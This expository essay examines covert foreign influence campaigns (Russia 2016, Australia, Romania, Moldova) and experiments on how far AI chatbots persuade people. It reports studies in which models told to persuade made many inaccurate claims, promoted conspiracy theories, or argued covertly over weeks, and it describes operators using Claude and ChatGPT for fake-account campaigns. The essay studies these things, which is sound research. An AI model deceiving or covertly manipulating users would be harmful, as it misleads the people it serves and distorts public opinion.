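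Even that comparison might miss the most important effect. If exchanges had no effect on 49,999 visitors but changed the mind of one man who later advised the Soviet leader, the average effect would be practically zero, but the consequences could be enormous. So a few individual cases cannot show that exchanges usually work, but they should not be dismissed as exceptions either. The best way to judge such a case is to trace a particular idea to a particular decision.

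*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista, traces how scientists influenced Soviet arms control policy. Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting since the 1950s, notably at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange for American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site to check that Moscow was keeping to its pause in testing. Soviet officials had for decades resisted such monitoring, which they saw as a cover for spying. Evangelista argues that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to be heard, but that once they reached the top leader, he could impose their ideas on everyone else. Gorbachev had more power to decide these questions than any American president could have.

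This is better evidence than Yakovlev's biography, because the proposal, the people who carried it and the decision are all known, and the decision came within months of the proposal. It does not rule out other motives. Gorbachev had stopped testing in August 1985, before the Americans arrived, and he wanted to save money and put pressure on Washington.

The Americans who influenced Gorbachev were working against their own government's policy, since the Reagan administration opposed a test ban and refused to join the Soviet pause in testing. Their influence was therefore not a simple success for American soft power, though Washington may still have benefited from it. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which the United States had long demanded, as part of a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. The scientists' sensors had made foreign monitoring easier to accept.

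## Sharp power and covert influence campaigns

The American scientists who influenced Gorbachev worked under their own names. Governments also run influence campaigns in which they hide their role, or silence critics and pay politicians. Since 2017, many writers have called this sharp power.

Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig of the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation that Congress funds, introduced the term "sharp power" in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2017. The foundation's *Sharp Power* (2017), published the next month, defines it as influence that "pierces, penetrates, or perforates" another country's politics and media. Walker and Ludwig thought Western analysts were wrong to dismiss Chinese and Russian efforts as failed charm offensives. In their view, Russia did not need people to admire its system if it could make democracy look worse, and China mainly wanted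 to suppress criticism, so polls about either country's image would not show whether these efforts were working.

*Sharp Power: Rising Authoritarian Influence* documents what the Chinese and Russian governments were doing in Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia, but not whether they changed any policy. Its argument also makes failure hard to recognise, because it doesn't treat unpopularity as evidence that sharp power has failed. Showing that sharp power worked therefore requires identifying criticism that it silenced or a decision that it changed.

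Nye agreed that sharp power was a real threat but defined it more narrowly than Walker and Ludwig, who wanted more scepticism even towards exchange programmes backed by authoritarian governments. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye argued that deception distinguishes sharp power from soft power. By this test, the Russian channel RT and China's Xinhua exercise soft power when they broadcast openly, however unwelcome the message, but China Radio International exercises sharp power when it secretly backs a foreign radio station. He applied the same test to the United States, which secretly funded anticommunist parties in Italy's 1948 election.

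Nye classed sharp power as a kind of hard power because deception limits a person's choices. That is debatable, because someone misled by a fake account, unlike someone robbed at gunpoint, thinks they made up their own mind. Unlike bribery and censorship, deception has to change beliefs, as persuasion does, so it faces most of the same obstacles.

| Method | Where it acts in the conversion chain | What still has to happen |
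|---|---|---|
| False identity | Reception and interpretation, since people may trust a fellow citizen more than a foreign ministry | Views, political costs and policy must all change |
| Censorship abroad | Rival messages, which never reach the audience | Often nothing, if the sender wants policy to stay as it is |
| Pressure on universities and media | Public discussion, which loses some of its critics | Leaders must feel less pressure as a result |
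| Payments to politicians | The decision itself, bypassing the public | The politician must have the power to deliver |
| Secret help for a candidate | The choice of who decides | The candidate must win and then do what the sender wants |

Censorship is the hardest of these to study because nobody can count the books that authors decided not to write. In one case that became public, the Australian publisher Allen & Unwin shelved *Silent Invasion*, a book by the academic Clive Hamilton about Chinese influence, in November 2017 because it feared legal action by Beijing's supporters. Another publisher released the book three months later, and the dispute gave it a lot of publicity.

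### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from these accounts.

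To look for an effect, the researchers used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov interviewed these users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts of every account the users followed, so they could count the Russian posts in each person's feed and check whether people with more of these posts changed their views more.

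One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to Russian posts, and most respondents had very few. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the influence campaign mostly reached people who already supported Donald Trump.

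Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For all but one of these 18 outcomes, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For voting, they estimated a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

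Even an effect at the top of that interval would probably not have changed the result. Hillary Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump's widest margin in those states was 0.77 points. If 0.78 percent of Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump, his lead among Twitter users would have grown by 1.56 points. Only about 21 percent of adults used Twitter, so his lead among all voters would have grown by about 0.3 points (0.21 × 1.56). This assumes that Twitter users in those states resembled the national sample and voted at the same rate as everyone else.

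The study has limits. One percent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to show much about how heavy exposure would affect an undecided voter. People were not randomly assigned to see the posts, and the researchers could not tell which ones people read. They also studied only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian content over two years.

The study also does not cover the emails that Russian intelligence stole from the Democratic Party and Clinton's campaign. These seem more likely to have mattered, because ordinary news organisations reported on them for weeks, reaching far more people than any fake account did.

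Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. If Moscow hoped for better relations, that was a poor result. Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats in December 2016, and the following summer Congress passed new sanctions and limited Donald Trump's power to lift them.

### Election interventions since 1946

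Russia's election interference followed a common practice. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000. The methods included campaign money, forged documents, public threats to cut aid and promises to increase it. A later version of the count includes more than 180 attempts, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*.

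Levin estimated the effect by adding interventions to a standard statistical model of how governments fare at the polls. In simplified form:

incumbent's vote share = β × intervention + effects of the economy, the previous vote and other factors

The intervention variable is 1 when the foreign power helped the incumbent, −1 when it helped a challenger and 0 when it stayed out. Across 698 elections in 121 countries, the variable's estimated coefficient, β, was about 3.2, so an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points. If those votes all came from the main opponent, the gap between the two would change by about six points.

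Levin then separated overt interventions, which the average voter knew about, from covert ones. He estimated that overt help was worth 5.4 points and covert help 2.3, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.4. He concluded that open interventions work better, but the difference of about 3 points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.7 if the two estimates are independent. The covert estimate is also not statistically distinguishable from zero in his main model, though it is when he restricts the comparison to 139 elections held in more similar circumstances.

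Open intervention in Levin's data is also very different from attraction. Before Yugoslavia's 2000 election, Washington used hard power by publicly promising to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* uses this as its leading example of a decisive intervention. He estimates that without it Milošević would have run neck and neck with his opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, who in fact won 51.7 percent in the first round.

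Great powers do not choose at random which elections to intervene in or how. Levin argues that they almost always work with a local party, which advises them on how voters will react. If they intervene openly where voters will welcome it and secretly where voters would resent it, open interventions will do better even if openness itself has no effect. Levin compares similar elections, which helps account for differences such as economic growth, but not for what a party privately knew about its chances. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, makes a similar point about his later book, that it is extremely difficult to separate the effects of intervention from everything else that influences voters.

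Levin measured how interventions affected votes and did not study what the winners did in office, but in some cases the policy result is fairly easy to guess. He estimates that Soviet help was important to Willy Brandt's narrow victory in West Germany in 1972, when Brandt's party won 230 seats to its rival's 225. Brandt was already pursuing better relations with the Soviet bloc, so Moscow did not have to persuade him to do so. By helping a sympathetic candidate win, a foreign government changes who makes the decision and may not need to change anyone's mind about the policy. But according to IERES's summary of Levin's book, *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, interventions in a country's first competitive election are usually ineffective or even counterproductive.

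### Australia's donations scandal

In June 2016 Sam Dastyari, a senator from Australia's opposition Labor party, stood next to the Chinese businessman and political donor Huang Xiangmo at a press conference for Chinese media. He appeared to endorse China's expansion in the South China Sea, against his party's platform. The day before, Labor's defence spokesman, Stephen Conroy, had criticised Beijing's conduct there. The New Daily's *Sam Dastyari's South China Sea stance revealed in secret recording* (2017) recounts a report that Huang had promised Labor A$400,000 and cancelled the donation when he heard Conroy's remarks. Dastyari denied speaking as a favour to Huang.

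If the aim was to change Labor's policy, it failed. Dastyari contradicted the party's platform, but the platform did not change. He was far from a pivotal decision-maker, and he soon lost influence. In late 2017 reporters revealed that he had warned Huang that his phone might be tapped, and a full recording of the press conference contradicted his earlier account. He then lost his senior positions in parliament. InDaily's *Dastyari quits Senate over Chinese links* (2017) records the end of his political career.

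Australia did change its policy on foreign interference. In *Speech introducing the National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Bill* (Turnbull, 2017), Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull told parliament on 7 December 2017 that security agencies lacked the legal tools to act. He distinguished legitimate influence from conduct that was "covert, coercive or corrupt," a broader test than Nye's. In June 2018, parliament passed one law that created new crimes of foreign interference and another that set up a public register for people who try to influence Australian politics on behalf of foreign governments and political organisations.

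Turnbull had ordered the report behind the laws in August 2016, more than a year before the recording emerged, so the scandal was not their only cause. But the scandal probably made the laws harder for Labor to oppose. In *Foreign influence* (Farrell and Dreyfus, 2018), two of the party's spokesmen welcomed both laws and called the job half done.

China's standing in Australia also suffered. In the Lowy Institute's annual poll, the share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly fell from 52 percent in 2018 to 32 percent in 2019. In August 2018 the government barred the Chinese company Huawei from supplying equipment for 5G networks. The donations scandal only partly explains these changes, because security agencies had technical reasons for the ban and other disputes with Beijing also influenced opinion.

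The new laws have achieved less than the reaction to the scandal might suggest. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the register had failed in its purpose. The Parliament of Australia's *Committee comment* describes very few registrations and almost no enforcement, and notes that journalists and parliamentary inquiries had revealed more about foreign influence than the register had. The government agreed and set aside A$2.1 million to rewrite the law. But courts have begun to apply the criminal offences. In September 2026 a Sydney judge sentenced the marketing executive Alexander Csergo to more than three years in prison for compiling reports for Chinese intelligence (Taipei Times, *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China*, 2026).

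### Romania and Moldova

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO and of aid to Ukraine, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had declared no campaign spending. Ten days later the president published intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign. They mentioned about 25,000 accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and payments of $381,000 to people who promoted him. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, two days before the runoff.

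This campaign may have come closer to choosing a head of state than all but a few other covert campaigns. The documents compared its methods to Russian operations but offered little public proof that Moscow had directed the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for a social media campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. He also had genuine supporters, many of them angry with the established parties. No study comparable to Eady and colleagues' has matched Romanians' TikTok feeds with their votes, so nobody knows how many votes the covert campaign won him.

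The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. His ally George Simion won 41 percent in the first round, and many of his voters saw the annulment as theft. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff with almost 54 percent. Romania kept supporting Ukraine and stayed firmly in NATO. But the campaign and the court's annulment both damaged trust in Romanian elections, which may have served whoever ran the campaign almost as well as a victory.

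Moldova's government was expecting interference in its 2024 presidential election and referendum on joining the European Union. Police said that in September and October a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had sent about $39 million from Russia to some 138,000 people to influence the two votes. The referendum passed by only about 10,500 votes. If even a tenth of the recipients voted no because of the money and would otherwise have voted yes, the payments cut the margin by more than half. The money could therefore have come close to deciding the result, but buying votes is payment, so this is not evidence of how well persuasion works.

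Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a BBC reporter went undercover in a network that offered Moldovans money to post pro-Russian material. Participants wrote some of the posts with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January. Moldova has about 2.4 million people, so this averages roughly one view per person per month, though some of the viewers were probably abroad.

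The governing pro-European party won 50.2 percent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, down from 52.8 percent and 63 seats in 2021. High energy prices and four years in office could explain the decline even without Russian interference. The government kept its majority and continued its application to join the EU. As in Romania, the response also had drawbacks, since the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign over alleged illegal funding.

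### Campaigns that use AI

AI companies have published much of what outsiders know about covert campaigns that use AI, because they can see what people ask their models to do. OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale has six levels, ranging from campaigns that stay within one community on one platform to those that provoke a policy response or another concrete action, or call for violence. OpenAI placed most of the campaigns it described in 2024 and 2025 near the bottom.

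In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to manage more than 100 fake people on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment, share or like. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seem to have preferred building lasting relationships to going viral, so low view counts may understate what they achieved. Anthropic could not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

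In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead with other tools, as part of a much larger effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with the posts about Takaichi, and her party won a landslide that month. Some of the wider effort aimed to frighten Chinese dissidents abroad into silence, which can succeed without persuading anyone.

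Independent researchers have the clearest evidence of how much content covert campaigns produce. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations, produced 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the nine months to May 2025, according to the research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech. Its monthly output more than tripled, which the researchers attribute to easily available AI tools.

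In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues at Clemson University studied DC Weekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American newspaper and began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found these articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. AI seems to have made the propaganda cheaper to produce without making it worse, but the experiment did not test how many people would have come across it.

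DC Weekly also helped spread a false story that reached Congress. In November 2023 it published the claim that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid. Senator Thom Tillis said that colleagues had raised the yachts as an argument against sending more. A claim repeated by a few senators could matter more than thousands of unread posts. Congress held up the aid for months before approving about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, but a dispute over border policy and divisions among House Republicans explain most of the delay. Legislators who already opposed the aid may just have found the story useful.

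Some campaigns may be trying to influence chatbots instead of people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time when asked about them. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5 percent of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had not covered. The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither measured whether users believed the answers.

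### Successes and failures that stay hidden

Publicly known covert campaigns are a biased sample. Suppose governments run 100 campaigns, of which ten change a policy. If investigators uncover half of the successes, because something visible happened, but only a tenth of the failures, the public will know of five successes and nine failures. Covert influence will seem to work about 36 percent of the time, although the true rate is 10 percent.

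AI companies' disclosures probably have the opposite bias. The companies are most likely to catch careless operators and heavy users of their products, and they close accounts before a campaign has time to grow. A more careful operator can run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company can see the requests. The consistently poor results in these disclosures are therefore good evidence that generating text is not enough to win an audience, but weaker evidence that every such campaign fails.

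Levin's data are less affected by either problem. He stopped at 2000 so that evidence of secret operations had time to emerge, and he relied partly on KGB records that a defector smuggled to the West and on investigations by the US Congress. These sources include failures that nobody had reason to publicize, such as Soviet efforts in India's 1977 election and American ones in Iran's in 1980. The data show no sign that secrecy makes an intervention more effective, and if anything, covert help moved fewer votes than overt help.

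Covert influence can change policy more effectively than attraction when it does not depend on persuading the public, for example when a state pays an official or helps a friendly candidate in a close race. The evidence is much weaker for persuasion under a false identity. It still needs an audience, and Russia's Twitter accounts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Hiding the sender may help a message that people would otherwise dismiss, as the greater success of pro-China influencers compared with Chinese state media suggests. But people can turn against the sender if it is exposed.

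A fairer estimate of how often covert campaigns work would require tracing every operation that an intelligence service approved, whatever its outcome, to the policy decision it was meant to influence. Historians can do this for parts of the Cold War, but the records needed for the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 will probably stay secret for decades.

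## Experiments on how far AI can persuade individuals

Covert campaigns that use AI have mostly had trouble finding an audience. Experiments on AI persuasion avoid that problem because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Participants usually rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, exchange typed messages with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, and in the main studies from 2025 and 2026 it is often around 10 points.

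### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers ran the conversations between December 2024 and May 2025, varying the models and their instructions to see how each change affected persuasion. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

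| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, at the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted across all the models:

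added effect ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

By this formula, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would gain about 3.2 points. OpenAI gained slightly more than that between August 2024 and March 2025 just by changing GPT-4o's post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond. The formula is less reliable for commercial models, whose developers all train them differently. Among those models alone, size had no clear effect.

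The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate thousands of successful conversations added almost nothing. In a second method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. Another model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the participant's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government could run a model of that size on its own computers, without the safeguards of a large AI company.

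Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists favour, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions and not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of this association.

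Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conditions, which the researchers estimated would move opinion by 15.9 points, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

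The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy probably constrains a persuader more when the facts clearly favour one side, because it is harder to find true things to say for the claim that the moon landings were fake than for a trade agreement. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in it, but telling the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theory.

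### Voters in three elections

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have hardly considered than about a candidate they have heard about for months. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, more than 5,800 people each talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Another 500 discussed a local ballot measure in the United States. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

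The effects on the American presidential race were small. Brewminate reports that Trump supporters who talked to an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to one that favoured Trump moved a little over two points towards him. The average shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and between 10 and 14 on the Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans probably had firm views of Trump and Harris by then, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics.

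A shift of four points does not mean that four percent of voters changed sides. Suppose 0 on the scale means certain support for Trump and 100 means certain support for Harris. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, and only people near the middle will switch.

Even so, these effects are larger than those of most political advertising. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements change a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 percent of the scale's range. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

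### Debaters, canvassers and typing speed

Governments already employ skilled human persuaders, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than those people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of people who argued for the same British policies in the same chat window. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

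| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was higher than the AI's average.

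The AI's lead seems to come from its writing speed. A typical debater took 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points. This is better evidence than the earlier study's correlation that the amount of information matters, though the limit also made the AI slower and its messages shorter. The result also suggests diminishing returns, because at 0.3 points per claim, 25 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points.

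Typing puts people at a disadvantage they would not have in a meeting. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words per minute would say about 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. An AI that speaks aloud also has to slow down to a pace listeners can follow, so its lead could be much smaller in spoken conversation. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) reports that an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans to try to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results depended on the topic and the person.

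### Donations and petitions

People's stated opinions are easier to change than their behavior. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

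Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did. The canvassing firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each, so a result based on a £1 bonus may not carry over to ordinary fundraising. Few people object to Save the Children, so the experiment tested getting people to act on a view they already hold.

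In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to leave the survey and enter their name and email address on another website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

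The techniques that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effects on opinion and on signing, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

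A government that wants to influence policy abroad may gain more by mobilising people who already agree with it than by converting opponents. Petitions and protests can draw politicians' attention to an issue even if overall opinion stays the same. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and politicians may give petitions less weight once they know how easily AI can produce them.

### Knowing a person and answering a person

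Many people worry that AI will persuade them by exploiting what it knows about them. Before 2025, the evidence on whether this works was mixed. *Tailored to you* describes 2024 work by Matz and colleagues that matched messages to people's psychological profiles, whereas *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones.

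The best-known evidence for a large effect is an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. In the first version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 82 percent higher than with a human opponent. A 50 percent chance with a human would become about 64 percent with GPT-4. Without the information, the odds with GPT-4 were 21 percent higher, which was not statistically significant.

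The true benefit of personalisation could be quite small despite the gap between 82 and 21 percent, because the experiment had only about 150 debates in each condition. The 95 percent intervals overlap heavily, running from 26 to 161 percent for the personalised version and from about −16 to 76 percent for the other. The second interval is calculated from the reported p-value.

Larger studies suggest that personalisation has a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. They gave models a participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on data that also included age, gender and politics, and used the same data to choose between replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political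 persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

These studies mostly test tailoring arguments to a person's profile, which is different from answering their objections. Suppose a government wants support for a fisheries treaty. If it knows that someone is a 50-year-old conservative, it can open with an argument about national security. But if that person says they would support a treaty that protected local boats, a chatbot can explain the treaty's provisions on local boats. It needs only their last message to do this. A profile may add little to a conversation because people readily say what bothers them.

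Conversation seems to persuade people more than a written message does, although Argyle and colleagues did not find a clear advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, talking to an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one, a difference of about three points. Some of that difference may come from the AI answering objections, but a conversation also contains more information than a short message. To separate these effects, researchers could give every participant the same number of claims and have the chatbot answer the participant's own objections in half of the conversations and someone else's in the other half.

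The profiles in these experiments also contained only a few personal details, such as age and politics, and a short written explanation. A chatbot that has helped someone for a year with their work, health and family problems would have far more information about them, and the person may trust it. Nobody can estimate the persuasive value of that information from such limited profiles.

### How long the effects last

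Much of AI's persuasive effect fades within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up is from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI gave no more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

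The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60 percent of it disappeared every month, almost none of the original 12.9 points would be left after ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). But 1.9 points remained, which suggests that a few people changed their minds for good or that most people kept a very small part of the change. This comparison is rough because it uses results from different studies.

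AI may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This would make it more useful to a government that only wants to reduce opposition than to one that needs active supporters.

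### Open and hidden persuasion

Participants in the debaters' experiment did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Lin and colleagues hid neither the AI's identity nor its goal, and it still changed people's views, so AI does not need secrecy to persuade people who have agreed to talk.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with an AI about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed their partner was an AI argued back less than those who believed it was a person, and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. People may defend their views on abortion or immigration more readily than their views on exercise.

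*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which hidden persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden arguments changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

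The yes-or-no question probably makes the gap look larger than it was, as the forced choice did in the experiment with Chinese videos. The effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about a tenfold difference. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had little time to fade.

The hidden arguments may have been weak, or most people may have heard few of them. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot moved those users by 10 points, the average effect would be 1 point. In that case, hidden persuasion could work much better on a subject people often ask about, such as their health or savings. But foreign policy comes up far less in most people's lives, so a government trying to win support for a military base or a UN vote would have the same difficulty reaching people.

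The evidence is less clear on whether ordinary chatbots influence people without anyone intending it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no meaningful effect from ordinary informational conversations, but a large one when researchers told the model to argue for a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, a voice assistant with no instructions to take a side moved opinion by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, more than a third of the 0.96 points that the most persuasive version achieved. The experiments used different models and subjects, and one used speech, any of which could explain the difference.

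### Attention, rivals and interests

Experiments have yet to show how many people would talk politics with an AI if nobody paid them. Once people start, they seem willing to continue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Getting people to start is harder. According to a *Science* news report, as summarised in 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If an AI moved those 73 by 13 points, average opinion among all 8,000 would change by about 0.1 points.

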